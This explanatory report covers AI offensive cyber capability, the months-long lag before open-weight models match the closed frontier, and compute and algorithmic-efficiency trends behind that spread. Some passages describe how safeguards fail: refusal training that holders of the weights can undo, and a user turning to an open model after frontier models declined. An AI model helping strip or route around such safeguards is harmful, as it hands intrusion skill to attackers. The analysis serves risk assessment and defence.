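# AI and offensive cyber capability: how fast it grows, what compute and algorithmic efficiency contribute, and how open-weight release spreads it

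## What offensive cyber capability is, and the argument about its spread

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find security weaknesses in computer systems, exploit them and carry an intrusion through. Until a few years ago the phrase described people: criminal groups, hired testers, the cyber units of states. It now describes AI models as well, and researchers measure it with tests, much as they measure a model's skill at mathematics. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has done so since 2023. In April 2026 two models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had yet recorded, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

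Developers offer the strongest of these models only through their own services. AISI estimates that four to seven months later, other companies publish models of similar ability that anyone can download and run. People disagree about whether each release gives serious attack capability to people who never had it, and whether defenders have fixed enough by then for the release not to matter much.

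### Vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and intrusions

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in the way someone has set it up, that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. Most are ordinary mistakes. For example, a programmer forgets a check, and a server sends one customer's records to another. Large programs contain many flaws like this, and nobody has a full list.

An exploit is a working method, usually a piece of code, for turning a flaw to use. Plenty of flaws merely crash a program, so getting from a flaw to an exploit can be hard, and testers measure the two skills apart. CyberGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), scores how well a model finds known vulnerabilities. ExploitBench scores how well it develops exploits for real ones. The rankings need not agree. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, beat the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6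 Sol at finding flaws and trailed both at exploiting them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. (Z.ai ran the exploit comparison itself.)

A patch is a corrected version of the software. It fixes the flaw only on machines where somebody installs it, and a hospital or a small firm may take months to do that, or never do it. The time between a fix becoming public and reaching users is called the patch gap. Defenders are at risk during this time because an attentive reader can use the published fix to find the flaw. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it.

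An intrusion is the whole break-in. The intruder may get in with an exploit, or often with a stolen password, but still has to explore the network, move between machines and reach whatever is worth stealing. One of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. AISI also sets short tasks that test one skill at a time. A model can do well on those and still lose track of what it is doing during a long intrusion, so any single number for "cyber capability" leaves out a lot.

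Defenders need the same skills. Someone has to find a flaw before the software maker can fix it, and researchers often write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. Companies also pay penetration testers to break into their networks. Testers differ from criminal attackers in having permission and in what they do after breaking in, but a model asked for help often cannot check either. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that models were improving in ways that could strengthen defences and could also enable attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale".

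Hugging Face, a website where developers publish open-weight models, investigated a breach that involved OpenAI's models. Axios reports that American frontier models declined to help because of their safeguards, so the company used GLM-5.2, whose weights are public.

Although attackers and defenders use the same skills, attackers have an advantage. They need only one flaw and can use it the same day, while defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and install it on every machine. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, but each discovery helps defenders only once somebody has written, tested and installed a fix.

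### Models, tokens and compute

The models in this report are large language models, programs that produce text, including computer code, by predicting what comes next. Their behaviour depends on a huge set of learned numbers called parameters or weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, with about 104 billion active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

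A developer sets the weights by training. Pre-training on a large body of text produces a base model. Post-training then adapts the base model to particular work, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens the behavior that led to success. Post-training seems to matter a great deal for cyber skill. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes the improvement to post-training, as TechNode (2026) reported. The new training included practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments.

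Training compute is the computation used to create a model, which the developer pays for once. Inference compute is the computation used to run the model, and users pay for it every time, usually by the token. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Testers control inference compute with a token budget, which caps how much a model may read and write in one attempt. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks and 100 million per run on a range.

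A model by itself only writes text. To attack or defend anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and keeps the work going over many steps. A better scaffold can raise a model's score without changing its weights, and so can elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to elicit their abilities. A published score therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the budget, so two laboratories can correctly report different figures for the same model.

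Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It rises as researchers find better training methods, model designs and data. One visible part of it is the number of tokens a model needs. On a coding benchmark that Z.ai built, GLM-5.3 completed 34.5% of tasks with roughly 75,000 output tokens per task, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed 29.5% with 120,000, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The comparison is rough because one model can use far more compute per token than another.

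The effects of compute and efficiency are hard to separate in practice. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the model's gains to substantially more post-training compute and to a reworked training system that made the extra compute effective. An outsider cannot tell from this how much each contributed.

### Closed and open-weight release

A closed model is one that people can reach only through a service its developer controls. The developer can watch for misuse, block requests, ban accounts or withdraw the model. It can also give some users more access than others. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. It gave Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber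 defenders and infrastructure providers. Starting in April, it had given an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). OpenAI also planned to open GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first. The closed frontier, meaning the best closed models at a given date, can therefore do more than ordinary customers can use it for.

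An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. This is a looser standard than "open source", which under the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires the training data and code. De Gregorio (2025) points out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that most open-weight models don't meet that definition. AISI lists several advantages of open weights: users can host the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks and rely on it not changing, and some safety research needs the weights. But nobody can recall the weights once they are published, and copies end up on private machines where nobody can monitor them.

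Developers of open-weight models often launch a model as a service and publish its weights some days later. Until then, as Maier remarked in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), "open-weight" describes only an intention. The table therefore gives the launch date and the weight release date separately.

| Model | Developer | Launch | Publication of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | None (closed) |
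| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | None (closed) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026, selected organisations | None (closed) |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | None (closed) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026, selected organisations | None (closed) |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | By 14 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | Scheduled for 27 July 2026 |
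| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August 2026 | Promised for two weeks after launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | None (closed) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026 | By 5 November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | None (closed) |

These open-weight models were announced before their weights were available to download. Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.2 was already circulating on 14 June in *GLM 5.2 Is Out* (2026), and SemiAnalysis, a research firm, dates the weights to 16 June. Fortune (2026) reported the launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July, while the download page, Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026), counted down to 27 July. Constantin (2026) lists the launch of K3.1 Pro under 23 October, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode reported the next day that they were out.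 These delays of about two days to two weeks are short compared with a lag of months, but a lag measured to a model's launch will be slightly shorter than one measured to the day an attacker could download it.

### The argument in six premises

Sophisticated attacks used to take money, time and rare expertise, which in practice meant states and large organisations. Criminals had found a way round some of this before capable models arrived, by renting ready-made kits for phishing and ransomware. De Gregorio argued in 2025 that open-weight models would push the trend further, for lone amateurs as well as criminal groups. The evidence was thin at that point. The main exhibit was DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model that scored over 90% on a test of offensive cyber knowledge, and the test was multiple choice. Researchers have since measured a good deal more, and the argument can now take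 a tighter form:

1. The offensive cyber capability of frontier models is rising fast.
2. The cost of any fixed level of that capability falls over time.
3. Open-weight models reach that level after a lag.
4. Safeguards do not hold once the weights are public.
5. Attackers with few resources can afford to run such models, and skill was what they lacked.
6. Defenders do not close the holes within the lag.

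If all six hold, open-weight release gives poorly resourced attackers abilities they did not have, while there are still holes to use them on.

Much of this depends on two lengths of time, both counted from the day a closed model reaches a new level of capability: the lag before open-weight models match it (*L*), and the time defenders take to deal with the vulnerabilities it exposes (*D*). If *D* is longer than *L*, attackers who rely on open-weight models have a window of *D* − *L*. With invented figures of six months for the lag and ten months for patching, the window is four months. If defenders finish in five months, there is no window. In practice, defenders finish at different times, and *D* is infinite for a machine that nobody ever updates.

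Each advance at the frontier exposes flaws that earlier models missed, giving attackers a new window before defenders fix them. If progress stopped, defenders would have one backlog to work through, and the published weights would matter less and less. But progress has continued. In 2025 De Gregorio described fully automated discovery of zero-days as difficult. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and devise new exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

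Falling costs matter to the argument in two ways. Cheaper training lets companies with fewer chips catch up with the frontier, and cheaper inference lets poorer users afford to run the resulting models. Prices at the frontier can also drop quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra and scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at under a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures reported by Rojas. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions fewer output tokens as well as better results. One test of office work proves nothing about hacking, but it shows the kind of change premise 2 describes.

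A lag measured in months can mislead when the frontier moves in jumps. A model six months behind may be close in ability or very far off, depending on how much the frontier advanced in that time. AISI found that the lag is narrowing, but cautions that this does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Whether premise 4 holds depends on what counts as a safeguard. Monitoring, filters and account bans all require control over access, which ends when the weights are published. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often undo it easily. Constantin reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that the model would have less hacking ability. Restoring a missing skill may be harder than removing a refusal, so premise 4 could be false for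 safeguards that cut data even if it is true for refusal training.

Many people who can download an open-weight model can't afford to run it. At one byte per parameter, K3.1 Pro takes up 2.8 terabytes of memory, which requires many data-centre chips. A small attacker would have to rent those chips or buy access from a company that hosts the model, and that company could in principle monitor its customers. The claim about skill is separate and probably harder to test. If criminal groups are limited mainly by laundering money, picking victims who will pay, or the fear of arrest, then a model that supplies technical skill changes less than the argument implies.

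The order of release gives defenders a head start. AISI calls the lag "preparation time", and Anthropic uses it that way. It released Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, a programme in which defenders use the company's models to secure critical software. Whether the head start is long enough depends more on how fast people write and install patches than on how fast those models find flaws.

Someone could accept all six premises and still favour open release. Even if release helps attackers, deciding whether developers should publish also requires judging what defenders and everyone else would lose without it. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as good for defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield", but conceded in the same post that it could not control how people used the model once the weights were released.

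## Theory: how compute and algorithmic efficiency raise a capability and spread it

A simple theory of how compute contributes to capability explains three of the six premises: frontier capability rises, any fixed level of capability becomes cheaper to reach, and open-weight models reach that level later. The theory can't predict how fast these changes happen, but it shows which quantities matter and how to interpret a lag of a given number of months.

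### Effective compute

A developer can get a better model by using more compute or better methods. Effective compute combines the two in one measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, *A*, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so *A* doubles when new methods reach the same level with half the compute. Effective compute is *A* × *T*, where *T* is the physical compute used in training. A developer that triples its compute while its methods become twice as efficient has six times the effective compute, and should end up with about the same model as a rival that kept the old methods and used six times the original compute. Similarly, effective compute for running a model is inference compute multiplied by the efficiency with which the model uses it.

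*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) relates performance to the money spent on training. Hardware prices determine how much computation a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance that computation yields. Both amounts grow over time, so a given level of performance gets cheaper. In the paper's example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which works out to a halving about every six months.

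"Performance" here means a narrow measure, such as a model's error rate on test data. Pilz and colleagues distinguish it from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the world, because performance improves smoothly while a capability may appear abruptly. Exploiting a software flaw is one such capability. Effective compute is therefore a better guide to when a developer will have a stronger model than to what that model will be able to do to a network.

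### The access effect and the performance effect

When performance gets cheaper, more people can afford any given level of it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which everyone, including the developers who spend the most, gets more performance for the money they already spend.

They illustrate both with three actors whose budgets stay fixed: a large developer, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At the start, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large developer reaches X first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large developer is well past X and may have found other capabilities that nobody else can reproduce, so a capability can spread widely while the leader keeps its lead.

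The wait is easy to calculate. Suppose a capability costs *F* to train today and the cost halves every *h* months. After *t* months it costs *F* × 2^(−*t*/*h*). An actor with budget *B* can afford it once the cost has fallen to *B*, which happens after

*t* = *h* × log₂(*F*/*B*) months.

In an example with invented figures, the capability costs $100 million, the actor has $1 million and the cost halves every eight months. The cost has to fall a hundredfold, which takes 6.6 halvings, or about 53 months. The table gives illustrative waits for other budgets and rates.

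| Budget, for a capability that costs $100 million today | Cost halves every 4 months | Every 8 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 13 months | 27 months | 40 months |
| $1 million | 27 months | 53 months | 80 months |
| $100,000 | 40 months | 80 months | 120 months |

Each tenfold cut in budget delays a capability by the same number of months, so even very poor actors reach it eventually. But an actor with $1 million stays 53 months behind one who keeps spending $100 million, because over those 53 months the richer actor also gets a hundredfold more for the money.

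In practice, the leaders' budgets grow. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that large developers were doubling their spending on training compute every two years. If the leader in the example did that, a capability level it first reached two years from now would cost $200 million at that point, and the actor with $1 million would reach it 61 months later. The theory predicts a long and growing lag for people who have to train their own models.

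### What open release changes

AISI found a lag of only four to seven months for open-weight models. The two results are compatible because an attacker who uses an open-weight model didn't have to train it. A company with far more money trained it and published the weights, so the formula should use that company's budget instead of the attacker's. With costs halving every eight months, a developer who can spend 60% of what the leader spent catches up in about six months. The lag then depends on how much the best-funded developer willing to publish its weights can spend, and how well it can match the leader's methods.

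The attacker still has to pay to run the model. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on one of its cyber ranges costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices. In the training example, $1 million bought nothing for 53 months. The same amount would pay for more than 21,000 of these runs.

Cheap runs also let a weaker model make up ground by trying again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Ten attempts with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success, but more attempts don't help a model that has no chance of succeeding. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, described roughly this change from no chance to some chance in CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*. He said that half a year earlier, an open-source model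 on a long, complex task "would just get lost", so there was no point in giving it more time. Cheaper models can now use the extra time, he said, and sometimes overtake a frontier model. The formula overstates the attacker's chances, though, because repeated attempts by one model tend to fail for the same reason, and on a defended network a failed attempt may alert someone.

The value of open weights depends on whether a capability comes from training compute or inference compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers a future in which training compute levels off while the inference compute spent on each task grows a hundredfold. Most of the expense would then be in running the model, and people who got the weights for free would still have to pay that in full. Open-weight models would therefore matter somewhat less, both for good and for harm. Ord makes an exception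 for people who need high performance on only a few tasks, since they can afford to spend heavily on each. In hacking, this exception fits an intruder targeting one valuable network better than a criminal group attacking thousands of small firms.

Running costs fall too, which weakens Ord's point over time. In response to a related argument by Ord, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the cost of reaching any given level of capability drops fast. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, fell more than 280-fold in about two years. Some of the saving comes from smaller models. According to *Small models, big threats* (2026), developers are rapidly compressing the abilities of large models into ones with under 30 billion parameters, which increasingly run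 on low-cost hardware.

### What a lag means in capability

The gap in ability that a given lag produces depends on how fast the frontier is moving. A convenient measure of ability is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Suppose the frontier's time horizon doubles every *d* months, and the best open-weight model lags the frontier by *L* months. The open-weight model then has the horizon that the frontier had *L* months ago. The frontier's horizon has since doubled *L*/*d* times, so it is now 2^(*L*/*d*) times the open-weight model's.

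AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of the doubling time *d*. AISI put it at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. It had earlier estimated the lag at six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

| Doubling time (*d*) | Lag (*L*) | Frontier's horizon as a multiple of the open-weight model's |
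|---|---|---|
| 8 months (estimate of November 2025) | 6 to 10 months (2025) | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| 4.7 months (estimate of February 2026) | 4 to 7 months (2026) | 1.8 to 2.8 |
| 4.7 months (estimate of February 2026) | 6 to 10 months (2025) | 2.4 to 4.4 |

The first two rows show that a shorter lag does not always mean a smaller gap in ability. The lag shrank by about a third, but the doubling time shrank by more, so the gap grew slightly. The lag would have had to fall to between 3.5 and 5.9 months to keep the gap constant.

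The figures fit a gap of roughly two to five times, but they don't show whether it is growing or narrowing. AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time covers the period since late 2024, including the months in which the older open-weight models came out. If it describes 2025 better than the earlier estimate did, the third row is the right starting point, and the gap has narrowed. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the 4.7-month trend. If the doubling time had fallen to three months by 2026, a lag of four to seven months would mean a gap of 2.5 to 5 times.

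The calculation depends mainly on steady exponential growth. AISI calls its exponential curve an imperfect model and "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". When progress comes in jumps, the formula can be very inaccurate. For example, if the frontier horizon stays flat for five months and then one release triples it, an open-weight model that had just caught up now has a third of the frontier's horizon, although its lag in time is close to zero.

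The formula also assumes the same lag for every kind of task. AISI's longest lag, just under seven months, comes from its cyber ranges, but AISI calculates time horizons only from its short tasks. On those tasks the lag was four to five months, which at a doubling time of 4.7 months gives a gap in time horizons of about 1.8 to 2.1 times.

### Relative advantage and absolute thresholds

Whether a twofold or threefold gap between frontier and open-weight models protects anyone depends on the target. Suppose that breaking into a certain kind of network requires a time horizon of four hours. The open-weight model reaches four hours *L* months after the frontier does. Because the threshold is fixed, only this lag matters to the network's owner, whether the frontier has meanwhile reached eight hours or eighty. The ratio matters in a contest, where the outcome depends on each side's ability relative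 to the other's.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, applies the same distinction to policy. Governments can target the frontier, where costs are high and few developers can compete, or a fixed capability, which gets cheaper every year. Toner treats hacking critical infrastructure as a fixed capability and concludes that restricting access can only buy time. Toner calls that time an "adaptation buffer", to be used for better security practices, new defensive tools and recovery plans.

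Relative advantage can still matter for security if defenders use the head start a closed frontier model gives them. Pilz and colleagues suggest this, and Toner accepts that it works to some extent in some cases. It seems most plausible for a large software company with access to the best models, engineers to check the results and a way to push fixes to its users.

This is much less plausible for a small hospital with old systems. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) discusses research on "trailing-edge" organisations, which face better-equipped attackers but lack the resources to adopt AI defences. Even well-funded defenders can be slow to adopt AI tools, because they have reliability requirements that attackers don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these tools have no standard quality checks, which makes them hard to adopt in critical sectors.

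Extra ability may add nothing against the weakest targets. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better digit reader adds little, and smaller developers have had time to catch up. A server with a well-known, unpatched flaw could be similar, because a stronger model has little advantage over one that can already break in reliably. Ziegler made the commercial version of this point to CyberScoop, saying that cheaper models matter more because they "are crossing a certain threshold" at which they become worth their price than because they are catching up.

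Thresholds are also harder to judge for open-weight models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured level than a closed one, because a well-resourced user can train it further after release. A model can also cross a threshold without anyone using it in an attack. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes three delays: the lag between release dates, the time a particular attacker needs to obtain an adequate model, and the time before anyone deploys an attack or a defence. AISI's lag measures only the first.

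### What would break the theory

The formula for the wait assumes that an efficiency gain helps every developer equally, but some methods may help only those with a great deal of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains this with a line that plots capability against the logarithm of training compute. Small and large developers gain equally if better methods raise the whole line by the same amount, but large developers gain more if the line gets steeper.

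Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that an algorithmic improvement can save more compute at larger scales. They trained small models using the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design that it largely replaced. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimate that the Transformer is several hundred times more efficient. Most of the other improvements they tested gave less than a twofold gain each, and the combined gain was less than tenfold.

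If that holds generally, costs fall more slowly for people with less money. Suppose the price of the $100 million capability halves every eight months until it reaches $10 million, and every sixteen months after that. The actor with $1 million then waits about 80 months instead of 53. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which better algorithms add nothing until the developer has enough compute to use them.

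Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters, tens of thousands of times fewer than a leading model of 2026, so the large estimates rest on a long extrapolation. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning, which seems to account for much of the recent gain in cyber skill. Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but suggest another explanation, that developers may have discovered methods that suit large scale because they were looking there. A developer short of chips would have good reason to look for methods that work with fewer.

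Scale-dependence would do little to protect anyone from an attacker who downloads a finished model, but it could still lengthen the lag if the companies that publish weights have much less compute than the leaders. Secrecy could also lengthen the lag. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. When leaders keep their methods secret, followers have to rediscover them, hire people who know them or rely on leaks, so *h* is longer for followers than for leaders. A shortage of good training data could also hold followers back, however cheap compute became.

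Someone who steals the weights of a closed model skips the lag. The lag can also shrink after a release, because published weights stay available while scaffolds and training methods improve. Toner mentions that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no time to prepare, because attackers would already have the weights.

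## Statistical estimates of compute growth and algorithmic progress

To forecast a wait or a lag, researchers need to know how fast developers add compute and how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. They can estimate compute from chip sales and company disclosures, but they can't observe the improvement in methods directly. Instead, they usually take the total improvement, subtract what extra compute explains, and call the rest algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues compare this approach to the way economists measure productivity. The remainder also includes anything else that improved over the same period, such as training data.

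### The 2024 regression

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected the results of more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard bodies of text. It measured performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token.

They started from a scaling law, a formula that other researchers had fitted to earlier experiments. In it, loss falls as the number of parameters, *N*, and the amount of training text, *D*, increase:

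loss = *E* + *a*/*N*^*α* + *b*/*D*^*β*

*E* is the loss that no model can remove, and *a*, *b*, *α* and *β* are constants. To account for progress over time, the equation uses "effective" values of *N* and *D* that grow by a constant percentage each year, so a billion parameters in 2020 are equivalent to a larger number in 2015. Fitting the equation gives a growth rate for each value. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is the sum of the two rates.

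Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, this trend implies that better methods had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so it accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the doublings in effective compute. Another method of attribution put compute's share of the improvement in performance at 60% to 95%.

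No pair of models in the data shows a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that the trend is not good evidence that a tiny model with modern methods could match a huge older one.

### Later estimates

Anson Ho, the study's first author, later compared it with newer studies from 2025 by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, by Aaron Scher, and by Ho with other colleagues. The comparison appears in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI models, chips and data centres. The newer studies mostly measure pre-training. The last column of the table converts each central estimate into a halving time.

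| Estimate | Yearly gain in training efficiency | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) | 7.6 months |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) | 7.6 months |
| Ho and other colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%) | 4.6 months |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) | 2.8 months |
| Ho's own best guess, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | 3.6 months |

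The range for the 2024 study is wider than the published one because it uses updated data.

The estimates have very wide ranges, mainly because good data are scarce. Each model needs a release date, a figure for training compute and a score that is comparable across years. Companies often don't disclose training compute, and benchmarks stop being useful once models do too well on them. Some researchers track the least compute that has reached a given score, but with so few models a single pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

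Regressions avoid this but depend on their assumptions. Ho's regression falsely assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate could therefore be much faster or slower than Ho's estimate, perhaps as much as nine times slower. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but still thinks the evidence as a whole favours a severalfold gain each year.

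This uncertainty greatly affects estimates of how quickly a capability spreads. If efficiency doubled each year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's original budget would need 80 months to match the leader's result through better methods alone. The wait would be 24 months at Ho's best guess and 14 months at the top of Ho's range.

### How much of the gain depends on scale and data

A tenfold efficiency gain every year seems hard to reconcile with how little some model designs have changed. Ho gives the example of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart. With a tenfold gain each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet their algorithms are fairly similar.

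Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild the 22,000-fold gain from its parts. The changes they tested in small experiments, combined with other studies' estimates for changes they couldn't test, accounted for less than 100-fold. Extrapolating their results to the far larger training runs of 2023 raised the total to 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, 88% of that came from two changes whose benefit depends on scale. The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer contributed 352-fold, and Chinchilla scaling, a better division of compute between model size and training text, contributed 3.7-fold.

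The total gain is a factor of 2.1 a year for developers who kept scaling up. For someone training at a very small scale, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected from Moore's law over ten years. If they are right, most of the measured progress in methods went to companies that were already buying more compute.

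The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by 63% each year. They are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the measured growth against that baseline is zero.

Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, while the study's conclusions extend to 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues did check that the two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the scaling trends is 25% larger or smaller than measured.

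Better data may explain much of the rest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with seven published recipes and seven public text datasets from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data improved results as much as using 12 times more compute, while the newest recipe was equivalent to 3.7 times more. Together, they improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, about half of what Ho and colleagues estimated.

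Everything used in this experiment was public, so a small developer could have downloaded it and achieved the same gains. But Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from messier text. They also say that many recipe changes helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can't detect.

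### How fast compute is growing

Estimates of compute are firmer, although several quantities go by that name and they grow at different rates.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× (90% interval 4× to 6×) | Since 2020 |
| Training compute of all notable AI models | 4.3× | Since 2010 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
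| Total computing power of AI chips | 3.3× | Since 2022 |
| Computing power of the largest AI data centre | 3.3× | Since August 2024 |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6× | One year, published November 2026 |

The fivefold figure for frontier models comes from Epoch AI, and the 4.3-fold figure for notable models comes from Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates the growth in chip sales, which is down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the slowdown may be a lull before the next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives the figure for total computing power, and its *Largest data center compute* reports that the record for computing power in a single data centre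 has doubled every seven months.

The compute used in training runs can't grow faster than the supply of chips forever, and its growth may already have slowed. Epoch AI once listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. In December 2026, Our World in Data's highest estimate was 9.4 × 10^26, for GPT-6 Astra. That is less than double in fourteen months, while fivefold annual growth would have produced more than a sixfold increase. But larger runs may be missing, because about half of the notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

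OpenAI's spending on compute is still growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. These figures cover more than training, but the growth is far faster than the doubling every two years that Pilz and colleagues cited for training budgets. A poorer developer that trains its own models is therefore trying to catch up with a leader whose budget is growing much faster than they assumed.

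Capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than raw computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the number of operations the chips can perform grew only 2.6-fold. Li's index also counts how fast chips fetch data from memory and exchange it with each other, which running a model requires and which has improved too. With more capacity, people can run more agents, or give each one longer to work, even if nobody trains a better model.

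### Prices, and models on home computers

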